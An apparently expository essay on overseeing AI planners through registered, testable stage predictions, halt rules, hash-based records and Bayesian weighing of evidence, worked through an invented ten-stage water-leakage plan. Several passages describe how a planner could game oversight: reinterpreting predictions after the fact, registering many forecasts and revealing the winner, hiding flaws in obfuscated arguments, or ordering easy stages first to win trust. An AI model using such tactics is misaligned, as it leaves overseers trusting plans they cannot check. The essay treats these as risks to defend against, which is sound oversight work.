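# Requiring AI planners to state testable predictions before each stage of a plan

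## Why ask a planner what should happen next

An AI planner is a system that proposes a course of action, such as a series of drug trials or a schedule of work on a city's water pipes. Its overseer, either a group of people or a trusted system acting for them, approves the plan and can stop it. When the planner knows much more about the subject than the overseer, the overseer has trouble telling a good plan from a bad one. Stage predictions are one way to address this. The planner divides the plan into stages, and before each stage runs, it states what the overseer should then observe, and with what probability, if the plan is going as described. If the observations turn out differently, a rule that the overseer set in advance determines whether the plan stops.

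A person can read a plan closely and still not know whether it will work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much people can help supervise them. A person can show a machine how to pick up a block. People can't demonstrate a backflip for an oddly built robot, but they can recognise a good one. In the hardest cases, people can't judge a behaviour without help, because it is too hard to understand or its flaw is too subtle to notice.

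Repairing leaky pipes may not save water. The European Union's *Good Practices on Leakage Management* (2015) warns that in a run-down network with a backlog of old leaks, repairs alone raise the pressure, which opens new leaks and leaves no net benefit. Someone who checked each repair in such a plan separately could approve them all and miss this effect.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023, Eric Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, separate systems fill different roles. Generative models take a goal as a prompt and produce competing plans, most of which go unused. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help choose one. Systems suited to particular tasks then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while others monitor the results.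 Drexler has in mind undertakings like building a factory or developing a drug, which already need many skills coordinated over time. A model of any capability could fill any of the roles, so the proposal does not depend on keeping the planner weak.

A planner has to write its plan in a form that other systems can act on, which helps the overseer. Drexler credits the need for concrete actions with "ensuring a basic form of interpretability". But an overseer can know exactly which valve will turn, and by how much, without knowing what will happen in the pipes. A plan may also be too long for people to check. In the discussion beneath Drexler's essay, one reader brought up using nanotechnology to reverse ageing, and another replied that the instructions would probably run to terabytes, which people would have to leave to other AIs to check.

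The essay covers monitoring in a single line: "Diverse, independent monitoring and evaluation mechanisms guide revision of plans." In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to how human institutions run ambitious projects, where "monitoring surfaces problems; plans revise based on results". Neither essay requires the planner to predict the outcome of an increment before it runs or gives a rule for when a bad result stops the work, so those parts of the scheme have to come from elsewhere.

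Predictions matter because monitoring only helps an overseer who can recognise a problem. Suppose the flow into a district falls by 9 litres per second after a valve change. An overseer who could not follow the plan cannot tell whether that drop is a success, a failure or noise, and a capable planner could probably find a good explanation for any number after the fact. If the planner, which claims to know what the plan will do, states a prediction before seeing the result, the overseer has a standard to judge the result against.

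### Arguments and plans

The overseer could instead ask for more argument. Irving and colleagues propose having two AI systems debate a question or a proposed action in front of a human judge, with each trying to win. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to follow only one line of the dispute, so debate can handle questions that are too long for the judge to check in full. Suppose one debater states the result of a long deterministic simulation and its state at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains the error, and the first debater gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check alone.

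All of this relies on the opponent being able to find the error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, discusses obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw so well that an opponent cannot point to it for the judge.

Carrying out a step of a plan, unlike making a step in an argument, produces a new observation that can be used to check the plan. A step in an argument only draws a further statement from earlier ones. A debater may show the judge some evidence, such as a small region of a huge image, but the image existed before the debate began. If nobody ever uncovers the coin, as Irving and colleagues remark, there is no useful debate about whether it landed heads. With a plan, somebody turns the valve, and by morning there is a flow reading that did not exist the day before. If the plan rests on a mistake about the pipes,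 that reading can differ from what the planner expected, even though nobody, including the planner, has located the mistake.

For the same reason, an overseer cannot skip ahead, whereas the judge of an argument can go straight to the disputed half. The result of stage 7 does not exist until stage 7 has run, and what stage 7 should be may depend on how stage 6 turned out. Irving and colleagues face this problem with robots and other systems that act on their surroundings. Such a system can compute each action only after taking the previous one, so they would hold a separate debate for every action. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, treats making and executing plans as one activity, practical cognition, and notes that it requires knowledge of the world. Some of that knowledge becomes available only during execution. Designs that seek safety guarantees try to address this by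 computing a plan's effects in advance from an explicit model of the world, which makes them depend heavily on that model.

The overseer gets the new observation only after the planner has acted. How much harm has been done by then depends on the stage and on how long the overseer waits before looking. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of delay for a burst pipe losing 10 litres per second. If the utility isolates the pipe within 15 minutes, it loses 9 cubic metres of water; after four hours it has lost 144. In the paper's model of one district in Amman, 105 of the 1,164 junctions were below the minimum operating pressure before any valve was adjusted. Customers at those junctions would notice a further drop in pressure well before an overseer read about it in a report.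 The utility can return a valve to its old setting the next day, but it cannot undo the demolition of a reservoir, and even an exact prediction would not prevent the harm done by that stage.

### A water network in ten stages

In an invented example with realistic numbers, an AI planner proposes ten stages of work to cut leakage in a city's water network. Stage 4 changes the settings of the pressure-reducing valves in one district. The district's night flow, which is the flow into it in the small hours when customers use least, is 75 litres per second. The planner predicts with 90% probability that the night flow will be between 40 and 60 litres per second after the change.

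The prediction concerns night flow because leakage can't be metered directly. According to Ofwat's *Leakage Reporting Methodology* (2026), a consultation by the water regulator for England and Wales, companies estimate leakage by subtracting the water delivered from the water put in, then check the figure against flows at night. Metered districts in those countries typically hold about 1,000 properties. A night flow of 75 litres per second would be 270 litres an hour for each of 1,000 properties, so the district in the example must be large. Much higher night flows have been recorded. Before the *Khayelitsha Pressure Management project* (2002) in Cape Town, the night flow was 1,600 cubic metres an hour, or about 444 litres per second. About three quarters of that was running into the sewers through leaking household plumbing, rather than out of burst pipes under the street.

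An engineer would find the planner's predicted fall to between 40 and 60 litres per second believable. The European Union document gives a rule of thumb that a 1% cut in average pressure reduces the flow from leaks by 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on the pipe material and the type of leak. Compounded over a 30% pressure cut, that would reduce 75 litres per second to between about 44 and 63 if the whole flow were leakage. Part of the flow is ordinary night use, which will probably fall less and so raises the likely result. The planner is still making a real commitment by setting the ceiling at 60, because the rule of thumb alone would allow slightly more.

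Parts of this already exist in proposals for real networks. Fasha and colleagues describe a language-model agent that would compare sensor readings with a hydraulic model's predictions every 5 to 15 minutes, flag deviations and adjust valves, with an operator approving critical functions. So far they have built the simulation, anomaly detection and written reports, but not the valve control. In their design, the expected values come from the hydraulic model, whereas a stage prediction comes from the planner. An overseer with a trusted model of this kind can use it to check the planner's forecast before the stage runs. Without such a model, the planner's forecast may be the only one available.

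Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide the work in *WaterAdmin* much as Drexler would. They argue that language-model agents suit high-level planning but may order physically impossible actions if they control equipment directly, so a separately trained optimiser sets the pumps and valves. On a simulated network of 97 nodes, the optimiser used 71.2% less energy with a language model's six-hour demand forecasts than without them.

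### One cycle

The cycle for stage 4 begins with registration. The planner commits to the range and the probability, along with details such as which meter and which nights count. The overseer stores the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed once the stage begins. At the same time, the overseer sets the halt rule, which specifies which deviations stop the plan and what happens then.

Then the valves are changed. The planner does not have to change them itself, and in an open agency another system or a crew would.

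Next the overseer reads the meter on the agreed nights. Ofwat notes that flow meters tend to under-register low flows, so a small part of any recorded fall may come from the meter itself.

The overseer then compares the reading with the record. A reading of 52 lies inside the range. A reading of 68 is a deviation, even though the flow has fallen and a report could present that as progress. A reading of 30 is also a deviation, because less water is entering the district than the planner thought likely. This could mean that less is leaking than predicted, or that a valve has shut off several streets. The planner gave the range a 90% probability, so by its own estimate one result in ten will fall outside the range when nothing is wrong, and the halt rule has to allow for that.

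The choice of threshold can determine whether the comparison detects anything. Fasha and colleagues suggest, as an example, flagging flows that differ from the model's prediction by 25%. When they simulated a burst of 30.1 litres per second, the largest increase in any one pipe was 10.5%, so a 25% threshold would have missed the burst. Their working version instead flagged changes above 1 litre per second and picked out 15 pipes around the burst.

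If the reading passes, the planner registers a prediction for stage 5 and the cycle repeats. If the halt rule applies, stage 5 does not begin, and the rule determines whether the valves return to their old settings or stay where they are while people investigate.

Whether stating predictions makes the city safer depends on what a correct prediction shows. In the simulated burst, average pressure across the district stayed at 40.2 metres, so a prediction of steady average pressure would have been correct whether or not the pipe broke. Similarly, a night flow of 52 might mean that leaks have slowed or that a street has no water. The overseer also needs a way to reject empty predictions, such as a night flow "between 10 and 74", which is almost certain to be correct. It is also unclear what a halt achieves once stage 4 has run, since a network left between two stages may be in worse shape than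 one that nobody touched.

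## What a testable stage prediction contains

An overseer cannot yet check a prediction of "between 40 and 60 litres per second". Flow varies from night to night, meters sometimes stop reporting, and a burst in the next district could change the figure independently of the valves. If the planner can decide which nights count after seeing the reading, it will usually find some that fit its prediction.

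A full stage prediction therefore has eight parts: the conditions assumed at the start, the action, the quantity observed, the instrument and who controls it, the time window, the outcomes it rules out, the probability, and the halt rule. The planner supplies the first seven. The overseer supplies the halt rule, which goes into the same record so that nobody can choose it later to fit the result. Here is the prediction for stage 4 of the invented water plan, beside a bad version.

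| Part | Stage 4 in full | What is wrong with "flow should improve" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Stages 1 to 3 are complete. Night flow averaged 72 to 78 litres per second over the last seven nights. There is no known burst, and every valve on the district boundary is shut. | The planner can blame any odd result on an unusual start. |
| Action | A crew lowers the outlet pressure of the district's pressure-reducing valves from 50 metres to 35. | With no action given, any other work in the district could explain the result. |
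| Quantity | Average flow into the district between 2 and 4 a.m. Also the pressure at the highest customer, the neighbouring district's night flow, and the number of calls about low pressure. | "Flow" could mean night flow, the daily total or the flow from one tap. |
| Instrument and control | The inlet meters of both districts, a pressure logger and the call centre's log. The overseer's staff run all of them, and the planner cannot write to any. | The planner can pick whichever meter moved the right way. |
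| Time window | Seven nights, starting on the third night after the change. | There is no deadline, so a failure is always "not yet". |
| Outcomes ruled out | Night flow below 40 or above 60. Pressure at the highest customer below 15 metres. A change of more than 3 litres per second next door. More than 40 calls. | A fall from 75 to 74 would count as an improvement. |
| Probability | 90% for the night flow, 98% for each of the other three, and 85% that all four hold. | "Should" could mean 55% or 99%. |
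| Halt rule | After any ruled-out outcome, stage 5 does not begin. If the highest customer's pressure is too low, the crew restores the old settings that day. Otherwise the settings stay while engineers investigate. With fewer than five nights of valid readings, the stage counts as untested and stage 5 waits. | Nothing happens after a bad result. |

The overseer has to check the starting conditions before anyone touches a valve, and if any of them fails, the stage does not run. If the check came afterwards, the planner could blame any failed prediction on the starting conditions.

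The overall probability is 85%, lower than the probability for any single quantity, because all four must come out as predicted. If misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 0.85. If the planner had given each quantity only 90%, all four would come out as predicted about 66% of the time, and the overseer would expect a deviation in about one stage out of three even when nothing was wrong.

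*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a simulated world for testing AI agents, requires forecasts in much this form. Its caretakers announce two actions they are about to take. The agent must then state three readings in advance, including the figure on a named tallyboard six clock ticks after the caretakers act. It gets one attempt, which a malformed answer uses up, and only exact answers count. In the meantime the agent cannot operate the feeder whose tallyboard it has to forecast, which makes it harder to force the reading to match its forecast. Exact answers suit a simulation with fixed rules, but forecasts about pipes need ranges and probabilities.

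An overseer also needs a rule for predictions that the planner leaves blank. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes software that makes an AI agent predict the next screen of an unfamiliar puzzle game before it moves. If the prediction is wrong, the software cancels the rest of the agent's plan. But the agent may leave some or all of the prediction blank, and if all of it is blank, the move goes ahead with the label "UNVERIFIED". Wu acknowledges that a mistaken plan can continue this way. Allowing blanks may be tolerable in a game, but it would let the planner for a city's water network skip the test whenever it was unsure. The halt rule above therefore also blocks the next stage when the current one is untested.

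### Goals, success criteria, invariants and postconditions

A goal is an outcome that somebody wants, but a planner also has to predict the unwanted effects it expects, such as 40 calls about weak showers when a city tries to reduce leakage. It also has to predict what will stay the same. For example, if someone has left a boundary valve open, water enters from the neighbouring district without passing the inlet meter, and the night flow falls as predicted. A change in the neighbouring district's meter reading, which should have stayed steady, reveals the error.

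A success criterion is a threshold that people have agreed counts as reaching the goal. If the city's criterion for stage 4 is a night flow below 60, a reading of 30 passes easily, even though it deviates from the prediction.

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout, such as a minimum pressure at the hospital. The overseer can impose one without understanding the plan, and a breach can stop the work regardless of what the planner predicted. But a plan that did nothing would satisfy most invariants, so satisfying them is poor evidence that the planner understands the pipes.

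Programmers use postconditions, which are statements that must be true when a routine finishes if certain other statements were true when it started. "The valves now stand at 35 metres" would be a reasonable postcondition for stage 4, but it could be true even if the flow did something nobody expected. A postcondition also has no probability attached. One failure means the code or its specification is wrong, whereas a stage prediction allows for an occasional miss.

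### Execution monitoring in classical planning

By the early 1970s, AI researchers were comparing the expected results of plans with the actual results. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the software behind a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made the plans. For each action, it had lists of the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts that the action makes true and the facts that the action makes false. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution.

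In the simplest example, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. STRIPS stores this plan in a triangle table, which has a column for each action. The top cell of a column lists the facts that the action makes true, and each cell below lists the ones that later actions have not undone. An extra column on the left lists facts that the plan needs from the start, such as the fact that the door joins the two rooms. STRIPS marks every fact that a later action or the goal depends on.

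PLANEX can then read off, for any point in the plan, the marked facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes and colleagues call each such set a kernel. Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, beginning with the goal:

1. If the box is already in room 1, the task is done and the robot stops.
2. Otherwise, if the robot and the box are both in room 2 and the door joins the rooms, the robot pushes the box through.
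3. Otherwise, if the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2 and the door joins the rooms, the robot goes through the door.
4. If none of these holds, perhaps because the box has turned up in room 3, PLANEX asks STRIPS for a new plan.

After the action, the system starts again from the top, so a mismatch has mild consequences. A robot that fails to get through the door tries again. In an imagined task from the same paper, a robot that is supposed to push a box under a window finds a different box already there and continues with that one.

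All this helped the robot finish its task, but it would have given an overseer little information, because PLANEX checked only what the rest of the plan needed. Fikes and colleagues wanted the table to show the important effects of each action "as opposed to side effects". In the box example, STRIPS predicts that the robot will end up in room 1 with the box, but PLANEX never checks the robot's location because nothing in the rest of the plan depends on it.

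PLANEX also tested its facts against the robot's own model of the world, which the robot updated as it went. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) describes a six-action task in which that model is wrong in three ways. One box is not where the model places it, another is missing from the model, and a door the model lists as open is shut. The robot bumps into the unlisted box, takes a picture of it and adds it to the model. When it finds the misplaced box, it learns that one of its planned pushes is unnecessary. At the shut door it gets a new plan that goes through two other doors, and it completes the task. The robot handles these errors well, but an overseer would want to know that the planner had been wrong three times in one small task, and the procedure neither counts such errors nor reports them.

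*Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) points out that PLANEX may repeat an action forever if the STRIPS model wrongly lists some effect for that action. The survey also covers later systems that try to identify which discrepancies matter. One of them simulates the rest of the program from the new situation and ignores the discrepancy if the program would still run. It would ignore a night flow of 68 after stage 4 if the crew could still carry out stage 5. But that reading matters a good deal to an overseer, because it suggests that the planner is wrong about the network.

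### What registration adds

Nobody had a reason to tamper with PLANEX's predictions, but a planner that gains from having its plan continue may have a reason to reinterpret its own. People do this even without bad intent. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) separates prediction, which tests an idea on new data, from "postdiction", which produces an idea from data already in hand. Hindsight bias makes the two easy to confuse, since an outcome looks more predictable once we know it. Vague predictions make the confusion worse. A researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health" can measure five outcomes and decide afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. A planner that predicts "flow should improve" can likewise decide afterwards which measure of flow counts.

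Nosek and colleagues recommend preregistration as a remedy. Researchers commit to an analysis plan before they know the outcomes, usually by posting it to an independent registry. The evidence that this improves published science is mixed. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which the rate of positive results dropped sharply once researchers had to register their main outcomes. But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors.

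Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, researchers rarely follow their registered plans perfectly, and they leave most departures unreported or report them unsystematically. Stage predictions should have less of this problem because the overseer takes the reading, so the planner doesn't report its own results.

Another objection is that registration does not improve a bad theory. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. In an early version of the paper, they imagine someone making a random prediction that happens to come true. They say nobody would think much of the "theory" behind it, and ask why registering the prediction should help. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist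 who promotes preregistration, replied sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He agrees that registration cannot make up for weak theory, but defends it on the narrower ground that it stops researchers from using the same data first to find a hypothesis and then to test it.

The objection applies to planners too. A planner with no real model of the district could apply the rule of thumb for pressure and leakage, predict 40 to 60, and be right. Registration would show only that the forecast came before the reading. A correct forecast is stronger evidence for the planner's account when it would have been unlikely to come true if that account were wrong, which is the concern behind Karl Popper's demand for severe tests. The record is somewhat more useful if the overseer also has the planner register its reasoning, such as how strongly it expects leakage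 to respond to pressure and how much of the night flow it attributes to ordinary use. The engineers then have particular assumptions to check if the forecast is wrong.

An explanation that comes after the result can still have value. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends preregistration in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), gives the example of searching a full database for a match with a criminal's DNA. The search produces the suspect, but the match is still strong evidence because an innocent person would almost certainly not match. Similarly, if the night flow is 68 and a crew finds a valve jammed half open, the overseer has good reason to accept that explanation. But the crew had to find the valve first, and the original prediction still failed.

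### Fixing the record in advance

Mayo quotes a definition of preregistration by Daniel Lakens and colleagues, on which the plan must be "demonstrably created without access to the data". A cryptographic hash is a cheap way for a planner to demonstrate this. It is a short code that a standard function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. The method takes four steps:

1. The planner writes the prediction in a file and adds a long random string at the end.
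2. It computes the file's hash, which with SHA-256 is 64 characters however long the file is.
3. Before the stage begins, a party that the planner does not control records the hash and the time it arrived.
4. Once the readings are in, the overseer computes the hash of the file again. If the two codes match, the file has not changed.

Changing a single digit in the file, say from 60 to 70, produces a completely different code, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The random string stops people from guessing the prediction from its code. Only 5,050 ranges have whole-number ends between 0 and 100, so without the string a laptop could hash a standard prediction with each range and find the right one almost at once.

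Secrecy is needed only sometimes. The overseer has to read the stage 4 prediction to approve it, but the crew and the people who read the meter do not need to. If they see only the hash, they cannot nudge the result towards the predicted range, knowingly or not.

Even with a hash, a planner can register twenty forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Nosek and colleagues see this weakness in AsPredicted, a website where researchers can fill in a preregistration form and keep it private forever. The risk grows when attempts take little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one psychological test on language models in 2,430 variations and got results from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion. An overseer can address this by accepting only one numbered registration per stage. If each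 record also contains the previous record's hash, nobody can remove a failed forecast unnoticed, because the next record would no longer match.

Ordinary version-control software does part of this job. In *Multi-Stage Registration*, Cas Goos recommends Git, which programmers use to keep every version of a file, saying that its updates are permanent and timestamped. But someone with enough access can rewrite a project's history, and the date on a change comes from the computer of the person who made it, so an outside party still has to keep the hashes. Wu used Git's hashes to lock in most versions of the Kepler software before their results existed. The log of the agent's moves had less protection. Wu forbade the agent to edit it, but the file system did not prevent edits.

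### Plans that adapt

For most long plans, the planner cannot write every prediction on the first day. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra. The traveller books the flights in advance but leaves lunch at Milan airport and the bus from Sydney for later, and then a delay in Hong Kong disrupts the last connection. The later stages of the water plan depend on earlier results in the same way.

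When there are only a few alternatives, the planner can register them as branches before stage 4 runs. If the night flow settles between 40 and 50, stage 5 moves to the next district. If it settles above 50 but no higher than 60, stage 5 is a leak survey in the same district. Any other reading triggers the halt rule. Every branch depends on a reading that the overseer takes, the branches do not overlap, and together with the halt rule they cover every possible result.

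The planner also gives each branch a probability, say 60% for the lower range and 30% for the upper. Without these probabilities, it could avoid being wrong by preparing a branch for everything that might happen, much as PLANEX could continue from any situation that still led to the goal. The planner may write instructions for a night flow of 68, which may be useful, but a reading of 68 still counts as a deviation.

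Someone can also build a bias into the branches. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who registers a plan to try a series of rules for excluding data and stop at the first one that yields a significant result. In the water example, a biased branch would keep adding nights to the window until the average drops below 60. Because the branch is in the record, the overseer can spot and refuse it before the stage runs.

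A plan with two branches after each of the first nine stages has 512 routes to stage 10, too many for anyone to write a careful prediction for each. The planner therefore registers a full prediction for the coming stage, along with the branches that lead out of it, and adds the later numbers once the results they depend on are in. Any prediction it registers early for a later stage is conditional, for example that if the stage 4 reading is between 40 and 50, a specified result will follow with 85% probability. If the plan takes the other branch, the prediction is untested and does not count for or against the planner.

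Nosek and colleagues warn that when scientists register one stage at a time, a later registration loses much of its value if an earlier stage reveals its outcome. Goos's rule is that what researchers know when they register a test should not be enough to predict its outcome reliably. A planner ought to learn from stage 4 before it forecasts stage 5, so the rule cannot apply to it in full. But the rule does exclude predictions that would probably come true even if stage 5 did nothing, such as a prediction that a meter showing a night flow of 52 after stage 4 will show 45 to 60 after stage 5. The planner has to predict something that stage 5 is supposed to change.

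Plans also change for reasons that no branch covers, and scientific registries have procedures for recording these changes. The Center for Open Science's *Answering your preregistration questions* allows amendments in most cases until the researchers know the study's outcomes. Under PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration*, an amended plan typically gets a new timestamp, and the old version stays in the record. In *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)*, the Open Science Framework asks researchers to describe the change, the reason for it and its likely effect on the study.

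Applied to stage predictions, these practices would let the planner submit a new version, with the same three explanations, until the stage begins. The overseer must then approve the stage again, since the new forecast may no longer justify the plan. Once the stage begins, the planner can't change the prediction. The reason for an amendment can itself be a warning. One of the framework's sample amendments moves a sampling site from a depth of 50 metres to 70 because the population under study was not at the expected depth, and adds that this should not affect the results. If a planner reported something similar, the overseer should ask what else the planner had wrong about the site.

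An event during the stage may require a decision that nobody planned. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who registers a study of infants and then discovers that some fall asleep during it. She can still add a rule about sleeping infants without spoiling the test, as long as she has not seen the outcomes. Likewise, if firefighters draw heavily on the district's hydrants for two nights, the overseer can drop those nights from the average, as long as whoever decides has not looked at the flow data.

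After a deviation, the failed prediction stays in the record unchanged. Suppose the night flow in stage 4 is 68 and the planner suggests that a valve has jammed. The planner adds that explanation to the record, dated to show that it came after the reading. It then registers a new stage, 4b, in which a crew frees the valve, and predicts with 90% probability that the average night flow over the following seven nights will be between 42 and 58. If the average is 51, the planner has one miss and one hit on its record.

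## How much a correct prediction shows

A correct prediction is stronger evidence that the planner is right the less likely it was to come true if the planner was wrong. Philosophers of science have long argued about this, and probability theory gives a way to calculate the strength of the evidence.

### What a theory forbids

Karl Popper, in the lecture *Science* (1957), describes telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain anything. In Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove to himself that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper thought this was a weakness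 because no behaviour could have counted against the theory, though its admirers saw it as a strength.

Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend, and astronomers checked this by photographing stars during the eclipse of 1919. Photographs that showed no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that every good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

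The planner's prediction for stage 4 is risky in this sense. An engineer who thought the new valve settings would have no effect would expect the night flow to stay near 75 litres per second, well outside the predicted range.

An overseer deciding whether stage 5 may begin needs some measure of how far a successful prediction should raise confidence. Popper's view doesn't provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he held that no evidence, including a passed test, could make a theory probable.

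Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, keeps Popper's idea and ties it to the probability of error. Data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably not have passed the test so well had it been false. Mayo calls the probability in the second condition the severity with which the claim has passed. Suppose a mistaken plan still has a 50% chance of producing each event the planner predicts. One correct prediction is a poor test, but ten in a row are a severe one, because a mistaken plan would produce them only once in 1,024 attempts. If the chance at each stage were 80%, a mistaken plan would get through all ten about 11% of the time.

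Registering a prediction does not make its test severe. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that a preregistered hypothesis can be tested less severely than an unregistered one. Rubin (2025) adds that when researchers may deviate from a registered plan, the deviations raise the error rate by an unknown amount, so readers can no longer judge severity in Mayo's sense. Stage predictions largely avoid Rubin's problem because the planner cannot change them once the stage begins. The overseer still has to judge how likely the prediction was to come true if the plan was mistaken.

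### The arithmetic of ten stages

Bayes' theorem turns the answer into a number. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the overseer's odds that the plan is sound before the result is known, and the posterior odds are those odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the plan is sound, divided by its probability if the plan is mistaken. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, I. J. Good credits Alan Turing with several of the rules for these ratios.

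In a simplified water plan, the planner registers one predicted event for each of the ten stages. Each event is 90% likely if the plan is sound and 50% likely if it is mistaken. A correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and a failed one multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. One success and one failure together reduce the odds to 36% of their starting value, because 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

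| Successes in ten stages | Chance if the plan is sound | Chance if it is mistaken | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 357 |
| 9 | 39% | 1.0% | 40 |
| 8 | 19% | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 12% | 0.49 |

An overseer who began with even odds would be at 357 to 1 after ten successes. One who began at 1 to 100, perhaps because earlier plans of this kind had gone badly, would be at about 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

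Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to plan ahead. Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence. Turing measured it in bans and decibans, by analogy with decibels. A more familiar unit is the bit, and as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. A success in the water plan adds log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and a failure takes away 2.32. If the plan is sound, nine stages in ten succeed on average, so the expected gain per stage is:

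0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits

Going from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes 9.97 bits. A sound plan yields an average of 0.53 bits per stage, so the overseer should expect to need about 19 stages (9.97 ÷ 0.53 = 18.8). Turing had noticed that one could estimate the number of trials in advance this way. The figure is only an average. Twelve straight successes would be enough, but 17 successes and two failures in 19 stages would leave the odds at 874 to 1. A sound plan has about a 42% chance of having odds of 1,000 to 1 or better after stage 19. After ten stages, the expected total is 5.3 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1.

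Evidence against a mistaken plan accumulates faster, at an average of 0.74 bits per stage, so the odds against the plan should reach 1,000 to 1 in about 14 stages. Good also lists a limit on misleading results. If a plan is mistaken, the chance that the evidence multiplies the odds in its favor by 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000.

This calculation assumes that the overseer has the right probabilities, and the 50% is harder to get than the 90%. The planner states the 90% in its registration, but the overseer has to estimate how likely the event would be if the planner were wrong, for example by asking what a simple rule of thumb would predict. If a mistaken plan would produce each event 80% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the planner is right by only 1.125, and ten successes multiply them by 3.2 instead of 357.

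### Why real stages show less

Good's condition for multiplying the ratios from different stages without adjustment is that the results must be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. For a plan, the second requirement is the one likely to fail. A planner that is wrong about the pipes may be wrong in a way that doesn't affect the early stages, and then one success makes the next more likely even though the plan is mistaken.

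Suppose a sound plan has a 90% chance of passing each of ten stages, while a mistaken plan has a 50% chance of passing the first and, after each success, an 80% chance of passing the next. The sound plan passes all ten stages 35% of the time and the mistaken plan 6.7% of the time, so ten successes multiply the odds that a plan is sound by about 5. If the mistaken plan's chance after each success were also 90%, the nine later successes would give no further evidence that the plan is sound.

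*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* gives the example of a severe pregnancy test that requires positive results on five different tests. But home pregnancy tests all detect the same hormone, and some fertility injections contain it. A woman who had recently had such an injection could get five false positives as easily as one. The water plan could have the same problem if one flow meter measures the result of every stage, or if every forecast rests on the same assumption about how leaks respond to pressure. The overseer learns more from a second kind of measurement, or from a stage that tests a different assumption, than from another success of the same sort. The correct ratio for each stage uses the probability of its result given everything that has happened so far.

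Planners also tend to put easy stages first, often with good reason, since early work on one quiet district costs little and does little harm if it goes wrong. But if a sound plan has a 90% chance of passing an easy stage and a mistaken plan has an 85% chance, five successes multiply the odds that the plan is sound by only 1.33. The expected weight of evidence from such a stage is about 0.016 bits, so it would take 34 of them to match one stage that a sound plan passes 90% of the time and a mistaken plan 50%. The overseer may therefore have learned very little from a long record of early successes by the time the plan reaches its first dangerous step. A planner could choose this order deliberately to gain the overseer's trust.

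Even informative predictions that prove correct on a small scale may not hold on a large one. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. A model that was a good local approximation under the old inputs can then do badly. Suppose leakage in a district is 60 litres per second at a pressure of 50 metres, and each 1% cut in pressure reduces it by about 1.5%. A small trial at 45 metres lowers leakage to 51.2 litres per second. A planner that draws a straight line through those two points could make several nearly correct predictions between 43 and 47 metres. At 20 metres, however, it would predict 7.4 litres per second, while the true figure is 15.2.

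The relation may also change. Lowering the pressure in one district barely changes the flow in the city's trunk mains, so single-district trials have not tested what happens when forty districts lower theirs and the flow in the mains does change.

### Predicting a result or explaining it afterwards

Suppose two planners give the same account of the district, one before the reading of 52 and one after. Philosophers disagree about whether the reading supports the first planner's account more than the second's. The predictivist thesis, as Maher (1988) calls it in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, holds that it does. Fitting a theory to facts already known is called accommodation.

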